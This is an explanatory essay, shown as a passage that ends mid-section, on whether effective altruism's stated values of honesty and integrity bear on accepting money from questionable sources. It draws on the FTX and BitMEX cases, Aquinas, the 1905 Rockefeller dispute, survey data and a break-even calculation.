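# Effective altruism's values of honesty and integrity, and money from questionable sources

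## Effective altruism, its stated values and the FTX collapse

Effective altruism is a set of ideas and a movement whose followers use evidence and argument to find out how to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Scholars at the University of Oxford first formalized the idea. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introductory essay on the movement's main website. According to the site's front page, *Find the best ways to help others*, over 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income to high-impact charities. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) sorts the work into four areas: global health, animal welfare, catastrophic risks such as pandemics and advanced AI, and the growth of the movement.

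Effective altruism's reasoning starts from differences in the cost of saving a life. *Effective altruism in depth* reports that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while the governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life at home. If these figures are even roughly right, where a gift goes can matter far more than its size.

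Earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income, follows from the same arithmetic. At the bednet price, a banker who gives away $50,000 a year would save about nine children annually, more than most people could save by working for a charity. Chappell defends the idea because indirect help is still help, but limits it to careers that are themselves permissible. A hitman cannot make up for the killings with donations, at least if one believes in moral constraints (rules against certain acts that hold even when breaking them would produce more good). Carmichael (2023), in *Questioning the philosophical foundations of Effective Altruism*, reports that the movement's career advisers recommend earning to give to perhaps 15% of effective altruists and warn against careers that involve fraud or violate other people's rights. Carmichael also concedes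 that some of the guidelines are soft. Advice that rules out seriously harmful careers only "in the vast majority of cases" lets someone decide that their own case is an exception.

Outsiders often equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so it is fair to ask whether effective altruists can accept moral constraints at all. Chappell says they can, since one may want to help others as effectively as possible and still hold that lying and stealing are off limits. His point is about the movement's ideas rather than its members' views, and Carmichael notes that a majority of the effective altruists who answered a 2017 survey described themselves as utilitarians.

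Much of the movement's money comes from very few people. In 2022 its largest institutional funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which drew most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The other major source was the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Chappell sees nothing wrong with courting such donors, since billionaires exist and it is better that they give well than badly, but leaves open whether dependence on a handful of them distorts the organisations they fund. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, argued that such dependence creates a conflict of interest and that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would damage the whole movement.

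### What the movement professes

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, published the fullest official statement on honesty in its 2017 *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*. One of the five principles is headed "Integrity". People who subscribe to it "strive to be honest and trustworthy" because "trust, cooperation, and accurate information are essential to doing good". They also commit to following the rules of good conduct that let communities thrive, and they "value the reputation of effective altruism".

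The Centre thus justified honesty by its usefulness. The 2017 text does not explicitly address whether people should still be honest when a lie looks more useful, although a promise to follow rules would be odd if it allowed people to break them whenever following them became a disadvantage.

Nobody enforces the principles either. The original plan was for a community panel to make recommendations when someone violated them. Effective altruists who discussed the plan worried that it would give one body too much influence and fix an official view of what the movement was. The Centre for Effective Altruism then scaled the plan back to a description of its own understanding, which others could endorse, and a small panel to advise the Centre on its own decisions. Community norms remained the only sanction. The Centre's page *What is effective altruism?* lists eleven organisations and five individuals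 as supporters, including the philosopher Peter Singer.

A new introductory essay for the general public, also titled *What is effective altruism?*, followed in August 2022. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote the final version, according to *Announcing a new introduction to effective altruism*. Todd named four values: prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. He included honesty under collaborative spirit because working together well "requires high standards of honesty, integrity, and compassion", and in the next sentence he rejected "ends justify the means" reasoning. That December, Todd restated the four values in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022). The newsletter was drafted before FTX fell, and he added that the collapse perhaps made it more important to repeat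 the values.

The essay has since been revised. In the version online in November 2026, the four headings are scope sensitivity, impartiality, scout mindset (wanting to see what is true more than to defend one's own view) and recognition of tradeoffs. Collaborative spirit is no longer listed. The sentence about honesty, integrity and compassion and the rejection of "ends justify the means" are still there, but they are now in a paragraph below the headings. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* opens with the same four headings. That page does not use the words "honesty" or "integrity", though the Centre repeats there that it wants to avoid ends-justify-the-means reasoning.

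Zachary Robinson (2024), on becoming the Centre's chief executive, gave a reason for the change in a footnote to *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*. He wrote that integrity seemed "extremely important" but "less unique to EA" than the four core principles, since many other communities would embrace it too. The change could easily be read as a quiet retreat after a scandal, but his reason is plausible, because a list of what sets a group apart will naturally omit what it shares with others, and the revisers kept the old sentence almost word for word. Still, a newcomer who reads only the headings will no longer learn that effective altruists hold themselves to any standard of honesty beyond seeking the truth.

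### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried was a student when the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, suggested that he earn to give. Bankman-Fried later founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency on its own account, and FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrencies. FTX grew into the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was the movement's most celebrated example of earning to give.

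The fraud centred on the link between FTX and Alameda. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets, that it would not use them, and that Alameda received no special treatment. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, explains in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that all of this was false. On his orders, colleagues changed FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, and billions of dollars of deposits went to Alameda. The money went into investments, real estate and political donations, and into repaying Alameda's lenders, to whom Bankman-Fried had given false financial statements. He also inflated FTX's revenues for investors and backdated contracts to conceal the fraud.

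In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, a total of $11 billion. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) repeats these figures, which match the prosecutors' own and cover losses at the time of the collapse. Kaplan acknowledged that some victims might get money back, but refused to count this in Bankman-Fried's favour.

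A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, half of what prosecutors had sought, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit over $11 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 and described the government's evidence as "robust". Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has since asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review his conviction and the forfeiture order, which he argues is an unconstitutional "crushing fine", as Law360 reports in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

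The movement's link to FTX was the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, which gave roughly $140 million according to press reports. The foundation's grant-making programme, the FTX Future Fund, paid for many effective altruist projects in 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned as the company failed. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and said that anyone who wants to do good should try to meet a standard of "honesty and integrity". MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to the fund, also published a condemnation. Organisations that had already spent FTX money, or were counting on more of it, had to assess their position, and some later gave money back.

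### The argument that the movement betrays its own values

The complaint that many people made after November 2022 was one of hypocrisy. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. The effective altruism movement professes honesty and integrity.
2. Accepting questionable money violates honesty and integrity.
3. The movement accepts questionable money.
4. Therefore the movement violates its own professed values.

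"Questionable money" here means money whose source or giver is open to serious moral objection. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

Premise 1 looks safe, because leading organisations signed the Centre's principles and the public introduction still contains the words. One could quibble that a movement without membership or enforcement cannot profess anything, and the Centre itself wrote in 2017 that its principles would become a shared vision only as far as they resonated with people.

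Premise 3 is true of the FTX money, at least with hindsight, since the donor had stolen from his customers. "The movement" is also a loose term here, because particular organisations took the grants and many effective altruists received none of the money. The charge of inconsistency holds only to the extent that the people who professed the values also took the money. In 2022 that overlap was considerable, given that the Future Fund's own team invoked honesty and integrity when they resigned.

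The dispute is mainly about premise 2. The official texts cover how effective altruists should themselves behave (tell the truth, be trustworthy, follow rules of good conduct), but none of them mentions whose gifts to accept. Concluding that a gift should be refused therefore requires a further claim, for instance that a recipient shares in the giver's wrong, or that a person of integrity does not profit from theft. The 2017 clause about good conduct might supply one, if refusing the proceeds of wrongdoing is among the rules that let communities thrive. A critic might add that the clause about reputation is weak support for refusal, because concern for reputation could just as well lead a charity to take the money and hide the donor's name.

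Simple cases suggest that the premise is too strong. A charity that knows a donor robbed his customers, but takes his money and praises his honesty at its annual dinner, has clearly lied. A charity that cashes a cheque from a respected businessman whom the police arrest a year later has told no lie and broken no promise. Whether it fell short in integrity depends on what it should have asked beforehand and what it does once it knows. The hard case is in between, where a charity knows what the donor did, says nothing false, and spends the money on bednets.

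A defender of the argument can retreat to a weaker premise, that accepting *some* questionable money in *some* circumstances violates honesty and integrity. Almost everyone will grant that, but the defender must then show that the disputed gifts fall within those circumstances, which is the main point of disagreement. Even if the movement acted consistently with its stated values, it could still have acted wrongly, because those values may be incomplete.

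### Causing the fraud, missing it and taking the money

Critics of the movement have tended to make several accusations at once: that effective altruist ideas caused the fraud, that effective altruists should have detected it, and that taking the money was itself wrong. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

The most dramatic accusation is that effective altruism's ideas contributed to the collapse. The journalist David Morris, whom Carmichael quotes, wrote that the movement's ethos "enabled and even encouraged the disaster at every step along the way". There is some evidence for this. At 20, Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian of the strictest kind, and earning to give offered him a moral reason to get very rich. Even Holden Karnofsky, a leading insider who co-founded Open Philanthropy, guessed that effective altruists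 had unusually high integrity "more despite utilitarianism than because of it".

However, the movement's published advice explicitly ruled out fraud. And when the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried after the collapse whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it was. If so, sincere belief in effective altruism can hardly have driven him, although the goodwill he gained from it may have helped him deceive people. But his word is poor evidence either way, because Kaplan found that he had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial. The foundation's $140 million was less than two cents for every dollar that customers lost, which seems little if he was stealing in order to give, but he may have meant to give the rest later. Whether effective altruism led him to commit fraud remains an open question, and perhaps nobody will ever settle it.

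Carmichael cites *The Economist*, which reported that many people inside and outside the movement were questioning its "failure to scrutinise its biggest funder". Bankman-Fried falsified records to hide the theft, and investors and lenders with far more money at stake and better access to the books missed it too. These facts are a good reply to the claim that charities should have uncovered the theft. They are a weaker reply to the claim that charities should have been warier of him, since some of his early colleagues had left Alameda in 2018 with doubts about his business ethics. They don't answer Rone's point about dependence on a single donor, because making that point required no inside knowledge.

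The four-step argument expresses the accusation about taking the money, which is independent of the others. If FTX had been solvent and honestly run, people who regard cryptocurrency as harmful speculation or a waste of energy would still have objected to its gifts. Carmichael quotes one commentator who suspected that MacAskill and his colleagues had always thought the business unethical but judged that the good it would pay for was worth it. The commentator offered this speculation about their motives only as a possibility, but someone could knowingly make that decision about a donor who had stolen nothing. And even if no outsider could have discovered the fraud, the depositors could still have said that the money was theirs.

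## What makes money questionable

Charities have also agonised over honestly earned money, such as a surgeon's savings, when the donor did something dreadful outside work. The depositors' complaint doesn't apply to this money, but the word "tainted" is used for both it and stolen money. *Tainted Money and Tainted Donors* (Moody and Pratt, 2020) separates problems with how someone made the money from problems with who is giving it, as does Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019). This distinction is useful, but its first category includes both theft and lawful trades that do harm. Most disputes fall into five kinds of case.

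### Five kinds of case

**Stolen money** belongs to someone else. If a bookkeeper steals $10,000 from an employer and gives it to a food bank, the employer can object that the food bank is holding the firm's money, however well the food bank spends it. FTX is a less clear example because it had some genuine revenue as well as its customers' deposits.

**Profits of an illegal trade** may have no owner to be returned to. A dealer who sells cannabis where the law forbids it takes cash from thousands of willing buyers, who got what they paid for. If the dealer gives $10,000 to the food bank, nobody has a claim to it except perhaps the state, which can often confiscate the proceeds of crime. The objection is that the dealer has no right to keep the money, and that a charity's gratitude may make the trade look more respectable.

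**Profits of a legal but harmful business**, such as a cigarette manufacturer, belong to the business, at least in law. People object that the company earned the money by selling something that kills many of its customers, so a charity that takes the money benefits from their deaths.

**Honest earnings of a person guilty of something else** raise no problem about the source. Suppose a surgeon convicted of sexual assault offers a hospital some savings from an ordinary salary. The objection is to the giver's standing, because a public gift would help the surgeon regain respect and might insult the victims. In a similar case recounted by Moody and Pratt, the University of Southern California turned down $5 million for female filmmakers offered by Harvey Weinstein, a film producer whom women had accused of sexual abuse.

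**Money from an unknown source, or from a donor who has been accused of wrongdoing**, may be innocent. *Dirty Money*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, describes a philosopher's relative whose charity was offered money by a foreign foundation. The foundation kept nearly everything about itself secret, and the relative assumed that its British bank had checked for money laundering. The objection is that the recipient was careless about a risk, and its strength depends on how much a charity ought to find out. Accusations can also be unfair to the donor. When a newspaper alleged widespread sexual harassment at a fundraising dinner of the President's Club, a British charity, some hospitals said they would return its donations. The club's trustees called the allegations unsubstantiated and, according to Prospect, some of the hospitals later changed their minds.

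A gift can also change categories after the charity has spent it. In the summer of 2022, FTX's money looked like the profits of a legal business that some people thought harmful, but by the end of the year it looked stolen.

### Aquinas on ill-gotten goods

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas asked when someone may give ill-gotten money to the poor. His answer, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether one may give alms out of ill-gotten goods?*, depends on who has a right to the money.

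Aquinas holds that a thief, a robber or a usurer (someone who lends at interest) owes the money to the person it came from and so may not give it away. In simony, the sale of sacred things such as church offices, the seller is wrong to take the money, but the buyer is also wrong to pay it and deserves to lose it, so it should go to the poor. Aquinas reserves the term "filthy lucre" for a third case, such as a prostitute's earnings. He considers the work sinful but sees no injustice in taking the payment, so she may keep the money or give it as alms.

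Aquinas extends the rule for simony to other deals in which both sides break the law. By that reasoning, the cannabis dealer *ought* to give the profits to charity, which is nearly the opposite of the modern worry about drug money. Even stolen money must go to good works if the thief can repay neither the owner nor the owner's heirs, according to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of the doctrine of restitution.

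He allows one exception for stolen goods. A person may keep or even take someone else's property to help another in extreme need if there is no other way to help, but must first ask the owner if that can be done without danger. This exception would rarely cover a charity, which can usually raise money elsewhere, though an effective altruist might be tempted to invoke it because a child without a bednet may well die. In the FTX case, nobody asked the depositors.

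The article also hints at two later disputes. Aquinas says that a prostitute's earnings could go to the poor but not to the altar, partly because of the scandal, so the same money might suit one recipient and not another. He also counts interest as theft, so in his view a modern bank could not give away its profits from lending. Which money counts as stolen depends on a theory of property, and people's views about property have changed.

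### Gladden, Rockefeller and Booth

The fortune of John D. Rockefeller, the head of Standard Oil, was similarly hard to classify. In March 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the Congregational churches' overseas missions, announced that he had given it $100,000. *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?* (Conley, 1969) describes the campaign that followed. Standard Oil had a reputation for squeezing out smaller competitors, fixing prices and putting unfair pressure on government. Washington Gladden, a well-known Congregationalist minister in Ohio, told his congregation, "We do not want this man's money", and wrote that it "does not rightfully belong to the man who gives it".

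Gladden wanted the Board to return the gift to Rockefeller, but if Rockefeller had no right to the money, as Gladden claimed, it should have gone to the people Standard Oil had cheated. Gladden's other objection is a better reason to return the gift. According to the historian David Mislin, in The Conversation's *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder...* (2019), Gladden argued that no gift could "compensate for the lowering of ideals and the blurring of consciences" that came with accepting it. This objection is about the money's effect on the churches, so it could be true even if Rockefeller was the rightful owner.

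The Board's defenders denied that the source of the money was their concern. A subcommittee declared that "before gifts are received the responsibility is not ours". Graham Taylor, a Chicago minister and social reformer, argued that a gift is separable from the person who acquired the money, and the religious newspaper *The Outlook* warned that harsh judgement of Rockefeller would frighten off other rich donors. But Conley reports that the Board's own agents had courted Rockefeller for at least two years, which weakens the subcommittee's position, because the Board had chosen whom to ask for money.

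Gladden took his case to the Board's annual meeting in Seattle that September. The first draft of his motion would have barred officers from soliciting money from people whose gains were "generally believed" to come from indefensible methods. The editor of a Congregationalist paper had objected that a mission board would find it almost impossible to judge donors' motives and business methods, as such a test would require. The final version dropped the reference to belief and covered only gains that donors *had* made by methods "morally indefensible or socially injurious". Officers would still have had to decide which gains those were, and the motion applied only to asking for money, not accepting it. The meeting set aside both Gladden's motion and a rival one. Of the 189 members who had earlier written to the Board about the gift, 164 wanted to keep it and 25 to return it.

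The best-known reply to Gladden's side is attributed to William Booth, founder of the Salvation Army. According to Prospect, he allegedly said that he would take all the money he could get and "wash it clean with the grateful tears of widows and orphans". Moody and Pratt doubt that he made another often-quoted remark, that the trouble with tainted money is that there "t'aint enough", but they say that he strongly favoured accepting such money. Francis Patton, president of Princeton Theological Seminary, took a similar view that year. A newspaper item, *The Camel and the Needle's Eye*, reports his view that doing good with tainted money may be the best way to remove the taint.

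### Whether money itself can carry guilt

Gladden's supporters and Booth both thought of money as clean or dirty, which is a natural way to think. *When tainted money should fund public goods* (Rahwan and Leuker, 2023) cites an experiment in which one-year-olds preferred one cookie from a "good" puppet to two from an "evil" one, although a large enough offer could overcome the aversion.

Money is not literally tainted by how it was obtained. Suppose a robber steals a $100 note and changes it at a shop for five twenties. The shopkeeper now holds the stolen note but has done nothing wrong. The robber still owes the victim $100, even though the twenties came from an ordinary exchange. The victim may also have a claim against anyone who receives the money from the robber as a gift.

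This point counts against Booth as much as against his opponents. If money cannot be dirty, good works cannot clean it, and if it belongs to a customer who was robbed, spending it on widows does not change who owns it. His saying is more plausible when the money has no other rightful owner, but then it means only that the money may as well do some good.

On one view, whether money is tainted depends only on whether it belongs to someone else and whether accepting it gives the donor a standing they should not have. A charity may then take a cigarette company's profits as long as it does not flatter the company. An unpublicised gift might meet that condition, though secrecy creates other problems.

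The philosopher in *Dirty Money* disagrees. He thinks it would be "sick and cynical" for a tobacco company to secretly channel profits to cancer research, and that even an unrelated charity should feel uncomfortable about living off an industry that has killed so many people. Since the imagined gift is secret, he cannot be worried only about the company's reputation. He seems to think that using the proceeds is objectionable in itself.

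But he also allows that someone who wins damages from a tobacco company might fittingly give them to cancer research. That money comes out of the same revenue, so the difference must lie in who is giving and why. In reply to a commenter on the post, he says a company that wanted to save lives would stop selling cigarettes.

A case without a donor is a better test. Suppose a contract killer dies and leaves a box of cash, which someone finds. There are no heirs, the police cannot trace the clients or the victims, and nobody will ever honour the killer's name. The finder can send the cash to a malaria charity or burn it. If using the proceeds of murder were wrong in itself, the finder would have a serious moral reason to burn the money. I suspect few people can see such a reason.

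If spending the money is a wrong that the lives saved outweigh, it is hard to say who is wronged. If the victims' families came forward, they would have a good complaint, but only that the money should go to them as compensation. Something similar may explain part of the unease about tobacco, because smokers whom a company misled may have a moral claim on its profits even where they have no legal one. If so, some profits of legal businesses are more like stolen money than they seem.

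This doesn't show that a charity should take the cigarette company's cheque. Accepting the money can encourage a living donor, and the charity can come to depend on them. But these reasons to refuse concern the effects of accepting and the relationship with the donor, and they will be stronger in some cases than in others. The mere fact that the money came from harm seems to add little to them.

### Pensions and Facebook shares

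Anyone who objects to profits from harm has to say where the objection stops. An ordinary pension fund may hold shares in tobacco, oil and arms companies, so a teacher who donates from such a pension is passing on some of those companies' profits. The objection could also cover Facebook shares, the source of much of effective altruism's largest surviving fortune. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose essay on tainted donations inspired part of Rahwan and Leuker's study, names Facebook and Google as companies that some people see as a force for good and others as dangerous. The wealth of AI companies is now open to the same dispute.

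This worry dates back to at least the fourth century, when the bishop Basil, whom Aquinas quotes, told heirs that one of their many ancestors had probably taken their property unjustly, although the heirs knew nothing about it. During the Rockefeller controversy, sceptics asked whether charities should also refuse money from the coal merchant who gave short measure. George Bernard Shaw went furthest, arguing in his *Preface to Major Barbara* that practically all the spare money in the country came from rent, interest and profit bound up with crime, drink and poverty, and that all money is therefore tainted.

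If that is right, a charity that refuses all tainted money must close. But some cases are clear even without a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable money. The bookkeeper's $10,000 is still stolen, even if nobody can say what to think about Facebook. So some people are wrong to infer that the charity may as well accept everything.

The reply works best for theft, where a definite person has a claim to the money. For profits from harm there is no sharp line, and cases can only be compared by degree. If 1% of the teacher's pension income comes from tobacco, then a gift of $1,000 contains about $10 of tobacco money, and the teacher had almost no say in how the companies behaved. The head of a cigarette company might give $1,000 that came entirely from cigarettes and from the donor's own decisions. Someone can consistently accept the first gift and refuse the second.

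The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the slightest trace of harm as a reason to refuse money. It also challenges people who refuse one fortune and accept another. They need to name a difference between the two, such as how much harm each business did or how much control each donor had over it. A common belief that one fortune is dirty is not enough.

### What the public and fundraisers accept

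Rahwan and Leuker ran two online experiments with US laypeople (2,019 and 2,566 participants) and one with 694 professional fundraisers to find out which differences people care about. Each participant read a short description of one offered donation and rated it on a six-point scale from "definitely reject" to "definitely accept". The researchers varied the type of donor and whether the gift would be anonymous. Laypeople judged a gift to a university, a museum or a charity, while fundraisers judged a gift to their own institution. The second experiment with laypeople and the one with fundraisers also compared gifts of $100 and $100,000.

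The table gives the share of participants who leaned towards accepting.

| Donor | Laypeople | Fundraisers |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from the fraud | 18% | not asked |
| Convicted of hiding a product's health risks, money from the crime | 22% | not asked |
| Convicted of sexual assault, money from elsewhere | 36% | not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from elsewhere | 52% | not asked |
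| Convicted of investment fraud, source not stated | 52% | 37% |
| Head of a company with disputed practices on race | 74% | 63% |
| Head of a company with disputed practices on privacy or the environment | over 85% | over 85% |

Across all the company heads, whose companies had no recent convictions, 84% of laypeople and 80% of fundraisers would accept a gift. The public's answers suggest that both the source of the money and the person giving it matter. Acceptance of the fraudster's gift fell from 52% to 18% when the money came from the fraud itself. Even when the money was clean, people were less willing to take it from someone convicted of sexual assault than from a fraudster.

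The 18% figure fits the view that ownership matters, since the money belonged to defrauded investors. The 22% figure for the health fraud fits less well. Customers who bought a dangerous product have a less direct claim to the profits than the investors have to their savings, yet participants rejected both gifts about as often. This is some evidence that participants object to more than theft, although they may have thought that the customers deserved their money back.

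A conviction in itself made a large difference. In a follow-up with 600 laypeople, the researchers made the descriptions of the donors more alike, and participants still preferred the donor without a conviction. Bankman-Fried had no conviction in early 2022, so he would probably have passed easily by this standard.

Fundraisers were more cautious about large gifts. They would accept 67% of the $100 gifts but only 50% of the $100,000 ones, and 25% of the large gifts from criminals. Laypeople slightly preferred large gifts, except from criminals, where they split about evenly. Anonymity made gifts slightly more acceptable to both groups, but among fundraisers the effect was not robust once the researchers controlled for other factors. Laypeople held universities and museums to a slightly higher standard than charities, which recalls Aquinas's distinction between the altar and the poor.

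The results are useful to a charity for predicting outrage, but they come from Americans answering hypothetical questions, and the laypeople were volunteers from an online panel whose average age was in the early thirties. Many of the professionals may also have answered without much practice. In a separate survey of 52 fundraisers, half had dealt with a controversial donor, and only about a third worked for an institution with a policy on such donors.

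A survey also can't settle what is right. Rahwan and Leuker say they take no normative position, and a majority for keeping a polluter's money is no more proof of what is right than the 164 letters were in 1905. Participants who wanted to reject a gift reported more anger and disgust. Emotion may have driven their judgements, or they may have been angry because they had judged the gift to be wrong.

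For effective altruists, the biggest gap in the study is that the researchers did not ask participants whether they would still refuse a gift if they knew how many lives it could save. They deliberately avoided spelling out what an institution would lose by refusing, because they expected that to make people more willing to accept. The largest gift was $100,000, which would save about 18 children if spent on bednets.

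## The argument that the good done justifies accepting the money

For anyone who believes that $5,500 saves a child, the obvious reason to accept a questionable gift is what it will buy. The argument runs:

1. The gift will do a great deal of good.
2. If the charity refuses it, the donor will spend the money on something worse.
3. Refusing does not undo the wrong the donor did.
4. The side costs of accepting, such as a scandal, are smaller than the good, or the charity can avoid them.
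5. Therefore the charity should accept.

Allan Barsky, a professor of social work, calls this the utilitarian case, but many people who aren't utilitarians would find it persuasive, since almost everyone thinks that saving lives matters a lot. On a question-and-answer site run by philosophers, Pudner and George (2008) discussed a simpler version attributed to Mother Teresa, that it doesn't matter where money came from once it belongs to someone who will use it well. Kalynne Pudner could think of only two reasons against accepting, both about effects: the gift might encourage wrongdoing, or people might take it as an endorsement. Pudner added that anyone who worries about endorsement has to show that people do see the gift that way and that this has bad results.

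### The charges against BitMEX's founders

Effective altruists argued about a real case well before FTX collapsed. Ben Delo, a major donor to the movement, had co-founded BitMEX, an exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of a cryptocurrency). Open Philanthropy had announced that he would initially provide around $5 million a year for its grants to protect humanity's long-term future. In October 2020, Julia Wise reported on the movement's online forum that US authorities had charged the company and several people, including Delo (*Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*, 2020). Open Philanthropy then dropped the partnership before receiving any of his money.

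In February 2021 Wise announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism was tightening its checks on large donors. Cullen O'Keefe replied in a comment the next morning, disclosing that he sat on the board of the Legal Priorities Project, a charity Delo had funded. He wanted effective altruist organisations to set "a very high standard" for refusing gifts because of a donor's wrongdoing, and thought they should keep taking Delo's money even if he was guilty of everything he was charged with. O'Keefe assumed that saving a life takes about $3,000, and he found it very implausible that refusing a gift the size of Delo's could do more good than accepting it.

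O'Keefe went through five worries that a charity might have:

- **Bad publicity.** He called this legitimate, but thought effective altruists were right to give it less weight than other charities do, especially when the critics' moral reasoning is poor.
- **Effects on the charity's incentives and culture.** The staff who know the big donors' identities could be kept apart from those who set priorities.
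- **Whitewashing the donor's past.** O'Keefe doubted that this was a real problem, because a person's good acts are relevant to an overall judgement of them.
- **"Blood money".** He had no worked-out answer, but said that bad people should probably have less money, not more.
- **A court reversing the gift** as a fraudulent transfer. He said he was no expert on this.

His answers to the first three worries relied heavily on anonymous giving, though Max Daniel, another commenter, replied that a donor who can threaten to reveal a secret gift could use that threat to pressure the charity. Commenters in the thread said the least about the worry over courts, which became a practical problem for organisations that had taken FTX grants after FTX failed.

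On 8 March 2021 O'Keefe wrote that a conversation had persuaded him that the Centre was "doing the right thing here", but that he couldn't disclose much about the conversation. In the forum's copy of *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders*, the long comment is now marked as no longer endorsed by its author. Since he gave no reasons, his change of mind doesn't help much in deciding which premise was wrong. It does suggest that people with private information about a donor may reach a different answer from people who have only public information.

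On 24 February 2022 Delo and his co-founder Arthur Hayes pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, and each agreed to pay $10 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*. Prosecutors said that the founders had claimed to serve no US customers, knowing this was false, and that Delo had altered a record to hide one customer's location. That June a judge sentenced Delo to 30 months' probation. President Trump pardoned him on 27 March 2025, along with Hayes, a third founder, a former employee and the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*.

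The pardon ended the legal consequences, but it doesn't change what happened. On the facts of the criminal case, Delo's fortune was closer to the cannabis dealer's profits than to the bookkeeper's $10,000, because the offence wasn't theft and most of BitMEX's customers were presumably willing traders. A class action filed in July 2026 could change that comparison. *Reform mega-donor Ben Delo named in Bitcoin "theft" lawsuit* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the suit alleges BitMEX traded against its own customers and kept nearly 623 bitcoin that it should have returned. BitMEX's chief executive calls the claims spurious.

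### A break-even calculation

O'Keefe compared lives saved with the benefits of refusing, but he put no number on those benefits. For example, a donor might offer a charity $1 million. If the charity refused, $200,000 of it would reach equally good causes anyway, so accepting would add $800,000. Accepting also carries some chance of a scandal that would cost those causes $20 million in donations.

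Accepting the money does more good on average if the amount it adds is greater than the chance of a scandal multiplied by the scandal's cost. If accepting adds $800,000 and a scandal would cost $20 million, the break-even chance is 4%, and the charity should refuse if the chance is higher. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Case | Amount added | Cost of scandal | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
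| Original example | $800,000 | $20 million | 4% |
| None of the money would reach good causes anyway | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Half of it would | $500,000 | $20 million | 2.5% |
| Nine-tenths of it would | $100,000 | $20 million | 0.5% |
| The donor would otherwise do harm equal to a $500,000 loss for good causes | $1.5 million | $20 million | 7.5% |
| Smaller scandal | $800,000 | $5 million | 16% |
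| Larger scandal | $800,000 | $100 million | 0.8% |
| Gift of $10 million, a fifth of which would reach good causes anyway | $8 million | $20 million | 40% |

Large gifts may be no safer than small ones, despite the last row, because a bigger donor may also mean a bigger scandal. If the cost of the scandal rises tenfold along with the gift, the break-even chance is 4% again.

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that saving a life costs between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (bednets). At those rates, the $800,000 would save roughly 145 to 229 people, and the money lost in a scandal would have saved about 3,600 to 5,700. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, accepting has an expected gain of $600,000, so a charity that turns the money down to avoid moral taint would save about 109 to 171 fewer people. If the chance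 is 10%, accepting has an expected loss of $1.2 million, or about 218 to 343 lives.

If saving a life costs less, a gift saves more lives, but a scandal that drives away donors also leads to more deaths, in the same proportion. The cost of saving a life therefore doesn't affect the break-even point, which is a problem for O'Keefe's appeal to the stakes.

The conversion also assumes that the money goes to charities like those GiveWell recommends. Delo meant his for work on long-term risks, which has no comparable estimate of the cost per life saved. Many effective altruists still consider such work an excellent bet, as Chappell notes, but a gift for it is less certain to do great good than a gift for bednets.

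The result also depends on whose losses the charity counts. It receives the whole $1 million, but other organisations that depend on the same donors would bear most of the $20 million loss from a scandal. If only $1 million of that loss would fall on the charity itself, its own budget gains on average from accepting the gift unless a scandal is certain. So even an honest and careful charity can reach the wrong answer if it counts only its own gains and losses, and the other organisations may not know about the gift.

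### What happens to refused money

The claim that a refused donor would spend the money worse is usually a guess. Barsky admits that we don't know what such donors will do, and that they might even find a better cause, but then assumes for the sake of argument that they would spend it worse.

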